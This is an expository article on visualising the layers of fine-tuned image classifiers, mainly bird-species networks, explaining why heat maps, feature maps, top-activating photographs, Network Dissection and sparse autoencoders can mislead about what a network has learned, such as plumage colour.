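# Visualising the layers of a fine-tuned network to check what it has learned, and when the pictures mislead

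## Transferred networks and the claim that one has learned plumage colour

Researchers try to find out what an image classifier has learned by visualising its layers, which means turning the numbers each layer computes into pictures. The practice is common with transferred networks, which are first trained on a large, general collection of photographs and then on a narrower task, such as telling bird species apart. A typical paper reports the accuracy, prints a few pictures from the inner layers in which a bird's breast or wing lights up, and concludes that the network has learned to recognise the plumage. That conclusion combines several claims, and the pictures rarely support all of them.

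### From a photograph to feature maps

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. A convolutional network processes these grids in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are blocks of weights, often three positions wide and three high, with one such square for every incoming grid. The network places a filter over one spot, multiplies each number under it by the matching weight and adds up the products. It usually replaces a negative result with zero. It repeats this across the whole picture. A filter with a weight of 2 for red and −1 each for green and blue responds strongly to a red crown but gives zero over white, grey or black, because the terms cancel.

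The filters in a layer work in parallel. Each one forms a channel, and the grid of a channel's responses to one photograph is called a feature map. The next layer takes all of these feature maps as its input, in place of red, green and blue, so its filters respond to combinations of what the previous filters picked out. Later layers generally have smaller grids and more channels. *SASP*, a bird classifier built on the widely used network ResNet-50 (Wang, 2025), turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 feature maps of only 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but its response depends on a wider area of the photograph.

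Depth matters for colour in particular. *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* (2021) summarises earlier work in which units in shallow layers were highly selective for colour and other basic properties, while units in deep layers responded to complex features tied to particular classes. (A unit is a single channel or neuron whose response someone is trying to interpret.)

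At the end, a standard ResNet averages each of the last feature maps into one number and computes a score for every species as a weighted sum:

score(s) = w(s,1) × a(1) + w(s,2) × a(2) + … + w(s,2048) × a(2048) + b(s)

Here a(k) is the average of feature map k, w(s,k) is its weight in the score for species s, and b(s) is a constant. Each species has its own weights, and the network predicts the species with the highest score.

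A vision transformer starts by cutting the photograph into square patches. The common model ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches. The network converts the colour values of each patch into a list of 768 numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. In each layer, every patch's list receives a weighted mix of information from all the patches. The network computes these weights, called "attention", by comparing the lists. A small network then processes each list separately. Attention can link a beak to a tail in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only neighbouring pixels. The values of a single entry in the lists, laid out over the 14 by 14 patches, form a grid much like a feature map.

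### Pretraining, fine-tuning and frozen networks

The weights start out meaningless. During training, a program compares the network's scores with the correct label and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this many thousands of times. Pretraining is the first round of training, often on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs of animals and objects.

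*Automated Detection of Gibbon Calls From Passive Acoustic Monitoring Data* describes two ways to transfer a pretrained network to a new task. Researchers can keep the pretrained weights fixed and train only a new classifier on top, which gives a frozen network, or they can fine-tune the network by letting some or all of the pretrained weights change. The pretrained layers of a frozen network stay the same, so whatever a picture of them shows was there before training on the new task began.

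Researchers start from pretrained networks because they lack data. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 from ImageNet weights on 200 bird species, and notes that training from scratch was unstable and led to much lower accuracy. Fine-tuning also often limits how much the pretrained layers change. In *Progressive Multi-stage Interactive Training in Mobile Network for Fine-grained Recognition*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained only the newly added layers for the first five passes through the data, then trained the pretrained layers with an initial step size one-tenth of that for the new layers. A network trained this way may keep much of what it learned in pretraining.

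### Two collections of birds

Much of the work on similar species uses CUB, the dataset introduced in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011). It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 5,994 for training, or about 30 per species. Paid online workers marked 15 body parts in each photograph and answered questions that yield 312 yes-or-no attributes. Most of these attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part; belly colour alone has 15 options. CUB is unusually convenient for studying plumage colour because the colours are already labelled.

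NABirds is a larger dataset, with 48,562 photographs in 555 categories. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues collected it with the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and described it in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (2015). Bird experts split a species into several categories where its sexes, ages or plumages look different, so two species of hawk became six categories.

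Similar species make a hard test because two species can look more alike than two photographs of the same species. Wah and colleagues point out that many sparrows are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers, while photographs of a single species vary widely in pose, lighting and background. Their 2011 baseline, which used colour histograms and local texture descriptors, named the species correctly 10.3% of the time from whole photographs, and 17.3% when they supplied the true positions of the body parts. Ten years later, the plain fine-tuned network that Wu and colleagues compared with their method reached 81.5%.

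Colour often distinguishes the species. Amazon parrots are mostly green, and experts tell the 35 species apart largely by patches of red, yellow, white or blue on the head, breast, shoulders and flight feathers. *Hierarchical image classification using transfer learning to improve deep learning model performance* (Kim, Baek and Kim, 2025) describes an earlier classifier that misidentified 16.7% of its test images of *Amazona vittata* as the similar *Amazona tucumana*. The treaty on trade in endangered species lists 16 of these parrots in its strictest category, so a misidentification may determine whether an inspector examines a shipment more closely.

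### How papers draw the inference

Researchers have long inferred learned attributes from the layers of fine-tuned bird networks. *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (2015) showed the image patches that most strongly activated several units and took them to indicate that the units respond to localised patterns of colour, texture and shape.

Wu and colleagues made a heat map for each of the last three stages of their network, an overlay marking the parts of a photograph held responsible for a decision. In a bird photograph, the shallowest of these stages lit up at several spots on the feathers, and the deepest lit up mainly at the eye and less so at the feathers and beak. Wu and colleagues call the eye the most distinguishing part and conclude that the training method helps the network capture more distinguishing features. The maps show that the eye region counts, but a reader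 who concludes that the eye itself distinguishes the species is adding an interpretation, since a face pattern, an eye ring or the colour of the crown would all light up much the same place.

*TorchPRISM* (Szandała, 2021) presents a tool that takes the responses of a network's last convolutional layer, finds the three strongest patterns of variation in them and displays these as red, green and blue over the photographs. Each colour stands for the same feature in every photograph in a batch. In a batch of three wolves and one coyote, Szandała saw a patch of aquamarine at the mouth and suggested that the mouth may be the main difference between the two animals for the network. But there was only one coyote, and an unusual jaw angle in that photograph could produce the same contrast. The sample code also loads a standard ImageNet network with no further training, so the picture is not evidence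 of what fine-tuning does.

Szandała also uses the tool to argue that a network has not learned a feature. Biologists regard the red marks under a black widow's abdomen as its most telling feature. The picture did not separate these marks from the rest of the spider, so Szandała concludes that the network does not distinguish them. That conclusion does not follow, because the display shows only three patterns and the red marks could be in a fourth.

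In *Bornean orangutan nest identification using computer vision and deep learning models*, Simon, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four ImageNet networks to decide whether a drone photograph of forest canopy contains an orangutan nest. Their best network exceeded 99% accuracy, and they made heat maps for five of its convolutional layers to see how it recognised a nest. Two of the layers highlighted the nest, two highlighted the corners of the image along with faint colours on the nest, and the last highlighted the upper right corner. Simon and colleagues conclude that the network identified the edge, shape and texture of nests. They do not explain the highlighted corners, which might point to a shortcut cue, meaning something that predicts the label in the training photographs without being the attribute of interest. Heat maps also show only locations, so the viewer has to infer which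 property of the nest is involved. Colour would fit the highlighted nests at least as well as texture, since the paper mentions that an ageing nest turns brown and stands out against the green canopy.

The same interpretation appears in applied work and in advice to newcomers. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025), which describes a system for protecting birds of prey near wind turbines, treats the heat map of a red kite as direct insight into the model's focus on wing shape and tail. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026), a guide for ecologists, recommends one heat-map method for species whose differences are as subtle as feather edges. Some researchers are more cautious. *Can explainable AI classify shrike (Laniidae) eggs by uncovering species-wide pigmentation patterns?* reports that a network identified the eggs of four shrike species with an accuracy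 of 0.957, but that the attempt to find out which pigmentation patterns mark each species was inconclusive.

### When the weights become a measuring instrument

A wrong caption under a heat map does little harm if the classifier only has to name birds, but it matters more when researchers use the network's weights as data. Sun (2026), in *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on photographs of more than 10,000 bird species and reached 87.6% accuracy on held-out photographs. The last layer of that network holds 512 weights for each species, the w(s,k) of the formula above. Sun treats each list of weights as a description of the species' appearance and the angle between two lists as the difference in appearance between two species. Sun uses these angles to reconstruct the history of bird diversity, and finds that birds reached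 about half of their present visual variety soon after the mass extinction 66 million years ago.

The argument then depends on whether the weights describe appearance. Sun infers that they represent shape, plumage and colour, partly from heat maps that cover the whole bird and leave out the background. Later in the paper, Sun cites the same maps as evidence that the network captures the overall body plan and not texture. Such maps are consistent with both interpretations, and would also be consistent with a network that relied on colour alone.

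Independent measurements give some support to the claim about shape. Among 198 species, the best-matching axis of the weights explained 32% of the variance in wing length, though only 6% in body mass. None of the 16 traits in that comparison is a colour, so the claim about colour has not been checked in this way. Many extinct species also clustered together, possibly, as Sun writes, because the images of them were skeletons or artists' reconstructions. Sun sensibly removed them from the later analyses, but the clustering suggests that the weights can reflect how people depict a species as well as how it looks. Images of living species could cause a milder version of the same problem. Seabirds, for instance, tend to appear against water, and the heat maps are the main evidence that backgrounds play no part.

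### Five claims in one sentence

"The network learned plumage colour" is shorthand for five claims. Their names are working labels introduced here, not established terms.

- **Response**: a unit responds where the coloured plumage is.
- **Attribute**: it responds to the colour, and not to something that occurs with the colour.
- **Acquisition**: fine-tuning produced this response.
- **Use**: the species decision depends on it.
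- **Generality**: it holds for new photographs.

Each can be true while the next is false. The heat maps of feathers and nests described above mainly give evidence about response, and some about use to the extent that they trace a decision to a region.

A unit can respond to a coloured part of a bird without having learned the colour. One that lights up on a yellow breast may respond to the streaks on it, or to breasts of any colour. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) gives a related example. A concept bottleneck model first scores attributes such as "black crown" and then derives the species from those scores. The model in this paper also maps where it reads each attribute. In one CUB photograph, the maps for crown and upperparts sat on the correct plumage, but the model confidently gave a colour that contradicts the CUB label. The paper attributes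 this mismatch to the part of the model that scores colour. For another bird, where the six most confident attributes were all blue and all contradicted the labels, it attributes the mismatch to CUB's labels or colour vocabulary. In neither case did reading from the right place establish that the colour was right.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined models whose training gave every photograph of a species the same attribute labels. The patches that most strongly supported an attribute were often on the head, even for attributes unrelated to the head. Such a model can predict wing colour correctly by identifying the species from its head and giving that species' usual wing colour.

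A unit that responds to plumage colour after fine-tuning may have been selective for colour before it began, and shallow layers contain many such units. Even a unit specific to birds could predate the bird task, because ImageNet has 59 bird categories with roughly 1,300 training photographs each, according to Van Horn and colleagues. Further training also doesn't always make a network better at distinguishing attributes. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), one network scored 46.3% on a test of telling local attributes apart in CUB before fine-tuning, and between 43.2% and 49.7% afterwards, depending on the training method.

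A network can learn colour without using it when colour cannot decide the case at hand. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) searched CUB for its two most similar species and found the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak, whose most likely attributes are identical. The grosbeak's bigger, heavier beak separates them. Fine-tuning could well strengthen a unit for blue plumage, since blue sets both birds apart from most of the other 198 species, and a picture of that unit would look convincing on either one. The network would still need a feature other than colour to tell the two apart. A claim that a network uses colour must therefore specify the decision, because the network can depend on colour for one pair of species and hardly at all for another.

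A network can use a rule that fits only the photographs at hand. For example, it might depend on blue plumage to name the Indigo Bunting and then miss the females, which are brown. A test on CUB may not expose this weakness. Van Horn and colleagues found that the workers who filtered its photographs had wrongly discarded an average of 11.6% of the correct images of each species, and that they tended to discard the hardest ones. Caltech also warns on the dataset's page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have already seen some of the test photographs.

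When Wu and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the CUB test photographs, the accuracy of the plain fine-tuned network fell from 81.5% to 14.1%, and that of the network trained with their own method fell from 87.0% to 59.9%. Accuracy on the original test photographs can therefore greatly overstate how accurate a network will be when the light changes. The figures do not isolate the effect of plumage colour, because the changes applied to the whole photograph and the most extreme settings leave it almost black.

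## Pictures of a layer's response to one photograph

The most direct way to visualise a layer is to give the network one photograph and draw the layer's feature maps as small pictures. Textbooks and tutorials teach the method with a few dozen lines of code. The pictures show the layer's real responses, but the colouring, scaling and choice of maps affect what a reader sees in them.

### From activations to a grid of small pictures

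*Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of Deep Learning with Python, demonstrates the method on a small network that tells cats from dogs. The network has five convolutional layers, separated by four pooling layers that shrink the feature maps. The code resizes a photograph of a cat to 180 by 180 pixels, runs the network on it and saves the output of all nine layers. The first layer gives 32 maps of 178 by 178 cells, and the last gives 512 maps of 7 by 7. The code then turns each map into a small coloured picture, 1,472 in all, and arranges the pictures in rows of sixteen.

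Written as a formula, the calculation behind each cell of a feature map is:

r(k, i, j) = max(0, b(k) + Σ w(k, m, n, c) × x(i + m, j + n, c))

Here r(k, i, j) is the response of channel k at position (i, j), and x holds the incoming grids. The sum runs over every position (m, n) in the filter and every incoming grid c. The constant bias b(k) raises or lowers the channel's responses everywhere. The outer step, max(0, …), is the ReLU (rectified linear unit).

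A channel uses the same weights at every position, so shifting the photograph shifts the response with it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this property, translation equivariance, among the advantages of convolutional layers. It also lets a viewer match a bright patch in a feature map to a place in the photograph.

In the cat network, the sixth channel of the first layer appears to respond to diagonal edges. According to the summary of the chapter by its publisher, Manning, the early maps keep much of the photograph's detail, while the deeper ones are emptier and seem to respond to parts such as an ear or an eye.

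Colour can still be read from the deepest layer, though less accurately than from an earlier one. *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* tested this with 1,000 photographs of clothes in ten colours and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The test averaged each feature map and predicted a garment's colour from the five garments with the most similar averages. The predictions were right 93.7% of the time with the second of the network's five blocks and 78.4% with the last, compared with the 10% that guessing would give. For texture, accuracy rose from 58.7% in the first block to 93.9% in the fourth. The test used all of a block's channels together, so someone looking through the maps one at a time might not find a single channel for red or blue.

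### A filter for blue

A filter that covers just one pixel is enough to show how a channel can earn the wrong name. Suppose its weights are −0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 1 for blue, its bias is 0, and each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A pixel from a blue wing, with values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, gives

(−0.5 × 0.2) + (−0.5 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.8) = 0.55

A grey pixel gives 0, and a green leaf gives a negative total, which the ReLU turns into 0. A pixel of sky, with values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, gives 0.4, so when the bird is flying, the channel responds to the whole sky at almost three-quarters of the strength of its response to the wing. "Blue plumage" can still seem a fair caption if the photograph shows the bird perched among leaves, because only the plumage then shows up in the map.

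A negative bias can remove the sky, but at a price:

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Response with bias 0 | Response with bias −0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue wing | 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| The same wing in half the light | 0.1, 0.15, 0.4 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Grey feather | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0 |

With a bias of −0.45, the channel ignores the sky but also misses the wing when the bird is in shade. With no bias, the shaded wing gets a weaker response than the sky. Later layers can distinguish the wing from the sky better because they can combine blue with the texture of feathers or the outline of a wing. But if the photograph contains no sky, a crude filter for blue would produce much the same picture as a real detector of blue plumage.

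### Colours and brightness that come from the display

Each cell in a feature map holds a single number, and the plotting program assigns it a colour from a scale. Deep Learning with Python uses the viridis scale, which runs from dark purple for low values through blue and green to yellow for high ones. On that scale, a blue wing would appear yellow in the feature map of the filter for blue. A yellow breast in such a picture indicates a strong response there, not the colour of the bird.

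Brightness can mislead more seriously, because the code in Deep Learning with Python rescales each map separately before colouring it. The code subtracts the map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by 64, adds 128 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 255.

Take a tiny photograph of four pixels, one from the blue wing and three grey. The filter for blue gives 0.55, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.1375 and a standard deviation of about 0.238. The wing pixel becomes

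(0.55 − 0.1375) / 0.238 × 64 + 128 ≈ 239

and each grey pixel becomes about 91. Now replace the wing with a grey pixel that has a trace of blue in it, with values of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Nobody would notice the tint by eye, and the filter's response to it is only 0.01. But the mean is now 0.0025 and the standard deviation about 0.00433, so the calculation is

(0.01 − 0.0025) / 0.00433 × 64 + 128 ≈ 239

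The three other pixels again become 91. The two pictures are identical, although one response is 55 times as strong as the other. This happens with any map because multiplying all its values by the same positive number also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by that number, so it cancels out.

A figure made this way therefore cannot show which of two channels responds more strongly, or whether one channel responds more strongly to one bird than to another. The second comparison is the one that matters for plumage. A "blue" channel could look just as active on a brown female as on a blue male.

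The rescaling can also show a response of zero in two different colours. In a map with some activity, zero can end up near 91, as above, which viridis shows as a dull blue. The code does not rescale a map that contains only zeros, so that map appears dark purple. The blue areas in such a figure may therefore be places where the channel did not respond at all.

*Interpretability*, an online tutorial by napsterinblue, borrows this code "almost verbatim" from François Chollet, who wrote Deep Learning with Python. Deleting the rescaling lines doesn't solve the problem if the channels are plotted one by one. According to Matplotlib's documentation, reproduced on pydocs, the library's image function by default maps the lowest value in an image to the bottom of the colour scale and the highest to the top. A peak response of 0.01 in one channel then gets the same bright yellow as a peak of 0.55 in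 another.

The remedy is to use one fixed range for all the maps being compared and print the scale beside them. The maps are then accurate, though most may look dark and dull, which is probably why tutorials rescale them.

### A few channels out of hundreds

Few figures show a whole layer. A row of eight maps covers 0.4% of the 2,048 channels in the last layer of a ResNet-50. *Hands-On Transfer Learning with Python* (Sarkar, Bali and Ghosh, 2018) shows "just a few of the layers" of its network because the network is so deep.

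An author who chooses the maps by eye is almost certain to find a striking match, even if the channels have nothing to do with birds. If each of the 2,048 channels had its strongest response in a random cell of a 7 by 7 map, about 42 of them (2,048 / 49) would peak in the cell that contains the breast, and any of these could be mistaken for a "breast channel".

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*, picked maps at random, which is a better approach. They used VGG-16, an older convolutional network, with its ImageNet weights and no fine-tuning, and looked at the 512 maps of its last pooling layer. On a photograph of a Pine Warbler from CUB, channel 464 responded to the tail and channel 19 to the background behind the bird. On a Black-capped Vireo, channel 464 responded to the head, so anyone who had seen only the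 warbler could have mistaken the channel for a tail detector. Wei and colleagues concluded that a single channel carries weak meaning at best, and built their method on the sum of all 512 maps.

The same view appears in other fields. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) describes a general drawback of convolutional networks: the evidence for a human concept is typically spread over many channels and layers, so no single filter matches it. If plumage colour is spread out this way, a search for a single channel for it will either fail or turn up one that happens to fit the photograph.

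In *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C*, Sherifi, Rustemi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise plant diseases and drew the responses of the first 16 channels in each of its eight convolutional layers. Because channel order is arbitrary, taking the first 16 avoids choosing by eye. However, it leaves out 832 of the 960 channels, including 240 of the 256 in the deepest layer. The researchers scaled the responses to between 0 and 1 and interpreted the sparse patches in the deeper maps as responses specific to disease. The figure uses only one test image, so it can't show whether a healthy leaf would produce similar patches.

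### Untrained networks give recognisable pictures too

A feature map that outlines a bird seems to show that the network has learned something about birds. One can check this by drawing the same map from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, did this with the summed maps of Wei and colleagues. They marked every cell where the sum was above its average for the photograph and drew a box around the marked area. They counted the box as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. On CUB, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet located the bird in 44.8% of the photographs. Untrained ResNet-50s averaged 41.8% over three sets of random weights. Using the whole photograph as the box gave 19.1%.

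Cao and Wu suspect that the ReLU is the cause. Backgrounds tend to be smoother than animals, and smooth areas are more likely to become zeros as they pass through the layers. Their experiments mostly support this. Accuracy dropped to 22.6% when they replaced the ReLU with a sigmoid, a function that levels off for large inputs, and to 30.5% when they kept only the first stage of the network. Some similar functions, which also suppress negative values and let positive ones grow, did better than the ReLU. An untrained vision transformer reached only 31.9%, against 48.6% for a trained one, so the effect is much weaker in vision transformers.

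A lesion on a diseased leaf is usually rougher than the healthy tissue around it, so an untrained network might also produce sparse patches over lesions in its deeper layers. To rule that out, Sherifi and colleagues would need to draw the same maps from a network with random weights.

A channel can look like an edge detector without having learned to be one. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) analysed a unit that applies one filter all over a small area, squares the results and adds them up. They proved that, apart from effects at the border, such a unit responds most strongly to a regular pattern of stripes. The filter's strongest frequency sets the direction and spacing of the stripes, and their exact position makes no difference. A filter filled with random numbers also has a strongest frequency, so a unit that uses one still responds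 most strongly to stripes with a particular direction and spacing.

Random networks also produce useful features. On greyscale versions of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, a simple classifier reached 53.2% accuracy using features from the best random network, 59.5% using features from the best trained one, and 28.2% using raw pixels. Saxe and colleagues recommended that researchers report results for random weights as well as trained ones, to separate what the architecture contributes from what learning adds.

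Rebuilding the photograph from a layer's activations is a more demanding test. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until a chosen layer's activations matched those for the original photograph. With an untrained VGG-19, they recovered a photograph of a monkey from every convolutional and pooling layer. With trained weights, they could rarely recover even the outlines from the fifth pooling layer. They had chosen each layer's random weights as the best of several draws, which favours the untrained network, but in the example they measured, weights from a single draw also gave better reconstructions than the trained ones. They conclude that when an untrained network gives similar pictures, the pictures reflect the architecture, not the training.

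He, Wang and colleagues (2017) followed up in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* by training a second network to turn a layer's activations back into the photograph. The reconstructions were again more accurate for an untrained VGG-16 than for a trained one, and the gap grew with depth. In AlexNet, an older and shallower network, the difference was very small. They suggest that training a network to classify makes it discard information that does not help tell the classes apart. Their error measure covers the colour values of every pixel, so the untrained layers must have kept much of the colour for the reconstructions to be accurate. When they left the second network untrained as well, outlines survived in reconstructions from the early layers, but the colours were lost.

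Finding plumage colour in a layer is weak evidence of learning, because a network with random weights also passes on most of what is in the photograph, including colour. Training can either discard the colour or make it easier to use, and the picture can be recognisable in both cases.

Training still matters. When Cao and Wu trained both kinds of ResNet-50 on the CUB species, the one that started from ImageNet weights reached 81.3% and the one that started from random weights reached 58.6%, although their maps had located the birds almost equally well before this training. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a smaller example, a network that separates cats from cars. In a two-dimensional plot of its features, an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class 78% of the time after training and about 62% before. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision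 models* (2026) compared 79 architectures with and without training, and found that the untrained networks share some structure, but that it differs strongly from what trained networks learn.

Scaling can also distort these comparisons. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, re-examined an earlier finding that an untrained network matched activity in the primary visual cortex better than a trained one. The untrained network's lead shrank from 0.030 to 0.005 when Leutenegger removed the scanning session's average response pattern from the brain data. The trained network did better in both datasets when Leutenegger fitted a model to predict the brain responses from the network's features.

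### Which of the five claims a feature map supports

A feature map on a fixed scale is good evidence for the response claim, but only for one channel and one photograph. It can also refute the attribute claim, because a single strong response to the sky rules out "blue plumage" as a description of the channel. Confirming the attribute claim is much harder, because the blue part of the bird may also stand out for reasons other than its colour.

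Wei and colleagues drew maps from a network that had not been fine-tuned on birds, and the maps still show responses to heads and tails. A similar response in a fine-tuned network may therefore have existed before fine-tuning. Researchers have to draw the same channel with its pretrained weights before they credit fine-tuning with the response.

A feature map doesn't show whether the network uses the channel, because the map depends only on the layers up to the one pictured, and later layers may ignore the channel. In the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, this can be checked with the formula for the species score, where channel k adds w(s,k) × a(k). If the weight w(s,k) is zero, the channel adds nothing, however bright its map is. The score also doesn't depend on where the channel responded, because a(k) is the average over the map's 49 cells. A response of 4.9 in one cell adds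 0.1 to a(k), whether that cell lies on the wing or in the sky.

As for generality, one photograph gives almost no information. Channel 464 went from a tail to a head with the second bird.

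## Naming a unit or sparse feature from the photographs that excite it most

A single photograph is a poor basis for naming a unit, so researchers usually look at many. They run the network over a dataset, rank the photographs by how strongly the unit responds to each, and name the unit after whatever the top photographs have in common. If the top nine all show blue birds, they call it a "blue plumage" unit. But the top photographs usually have several things in common, and another dataset might put different photographs at the top.

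### Ranking photographs by response

A channel produces a grid of responses for each photograph, but ranking the photographs requires one number for each. Researchers use either the highest response in the grid or the average, and the choice can change the order. Suppose a channel responds at 4.9 to a small red crown in one cell of a 7 by 7 map, and at 0 in the other cells. In a photograph of a reddish sunset, it responds at 0.2 in every cell. The crown ranks higher by the highest response (4.9 against 0.2), but the sunset ranks higher by the average (0.2 against 0.1). In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) chose top photographs by the average, but used the maximum where other measures needed a single response per photograph.

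Most papers leave readers to judge by eye what the top photographs share. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) instead uses the attribute labels in CUB to measure how consistently a concept appears in those photographs. The result needs to be compared with how often the concept appears in the rest of the dataset. Most birds have dark eyes, for instance, so "dark eye" would fit the top photographs of almost any unit.

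CUB has about 59 photographs of each species, so the ten that excite a unit most may all show male Indigo Buntings. These birds share blue plumage, a short conical beak, a small body and perhaps a typical background, and the ranking gives no reason to name the unit after the colour rather than one of the other features.

### Scoring a unit against labelled regions

In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the reader's eye with a formula. Their method, *Network Dissection*, uses a collection of photographs with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, many of them attached to particular regions. For each unit, it finds the response level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of its photograph, marks the area above that level, and compares this area with the area labelled for each concept:

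IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|

Both sums run over the photographs x. M(k, x) is the area marked for unit k, and L(c, x) is the area labelled with concept c. The top of the fraction counts the pixels that lie in both areas, and the bottom counts those that lie in at least one. The score, called intersection over union, runs from 0 to 1. A unit is named after its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

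That threshold is low. If the two areas are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. The name also has to come from the list of labelled concepts. Suppose a unit responds to feathers of any colour, and the collection happens to contain many blue birds. The marked area comes to 100,000 pixels, of which 60,000 are blue, and the label "blue" covers 90,000 pixels in all. The score for "blue" is

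60,000 / (100,000 + 90,000 − 60,000) ≈ 0.46

If the list has no entry for feathers, the unit goes down as a detector of blue.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that Network Dissection has a more basic weakness. It tries to match single units to single concepts, but a concept can be spread over several units, and one unit can respond to several concepts.

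### Why one unit can have several meanings

A layer with 768 units has room for only 768 concepts if each concept gets a unit to itself. A network that classifies photographs could make use of many more. According to the superposition hypothesis, it fits them in by representing each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of responses across many units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea as

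x = a(1) × f(1) + a(2) × f(2) + … + a(m) × f(m)

Here x is the list of a layer's activations, each f(j) is the direction for one concept, and a(j) is how strongly that concept is present. The number of concepts, m, is much larger than the number of units. The layer can represent this many concepts because most of the a(j) are zero for any given photograph.

Two channels and three concepts are enough to show the effect:

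| In the photograph | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast, strength 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Open water, strength 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hooked beak, strength 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Yellow breast at 0.6 and open water at 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Channel A responds to two unrelated features: yellow breasts, with a response of 1, and hooked beaks, with a response of 0.6. In a dataset with enough yellow-breasted birds, every photograph at the top of the channel's ranking would show a yellow breast. The hooked beaks would appear further down, where few people look, so someone naming the channel from its top photographs would call it "yellow breast" and miss its response to beaks.

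The last row of the table shows the drawback of packing concepts so tightly. A yellow-breasted bird near water can produce exactly the same activations as a hooked beak, so the later layers process the two identically. If such coincidences are rare, they do little harm.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. Researchers train it on the activations of one layer while they leave the image network itself alone. Stevens and colleagues use the standard form:

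z = max(0, W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list z. Each entry of z is the activation of one sparse feature. The second line, the decoder, uses z to compute x̂, a reconstruction of the activations. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. b_enc and b_dec are constants that training also adjusts. Stevens and colleagues applied this to a vision transformer with 768 activations per patch and gave the dictionary 24,576 features, 32 times as many.

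Training minimises the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z(1) + z(2) + … + z(n))

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the total activation of the features, with weight λ. Together they favour an accurate description that uses few features. Other versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest activations, such as the top 32, and sets the rest to zero.

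In the example above, a sparse autoencoder with three well-chosen features can describe the activations (0.6, 0.8) exactly by using either "hooked beak" at strength 1, for a total of 1, or "yellow breast" at 0.6 with "open water" at 0.8, for a total of 1.4. The penalty increases with the total, so the autoencoder uses "hooked beak". If yellow breasts and open water rarely appear together, this is correct for most photographs with these activations, but it mislabels a yellow-breasted bird beside a lake.

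For the same reason, training gives a sparse autoencoder little incentive to separate things that always occur together, since one feature for both is penalised less than two. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list this merging among the method's known failures in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Another is splitting, in which one concept is divided among several features. A third is absorption, in which a general feature develops gaps where more specialised features activate instead. For example, a feature for blue plumage might not activate on Blue Jays because a separate Blue Jay feature covers them.

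A sparse feature needs a name just as a channel does, and researchers mostly find one in the same way, by looking at the photographs that activate it most strongly.

### Brazil or lamps

Stevens and colleagues give an example of how the choice of photographs can change a feature's name. They compared sparse features from CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images alone. One CLIP feature responded to the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach. It did not respond to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag.

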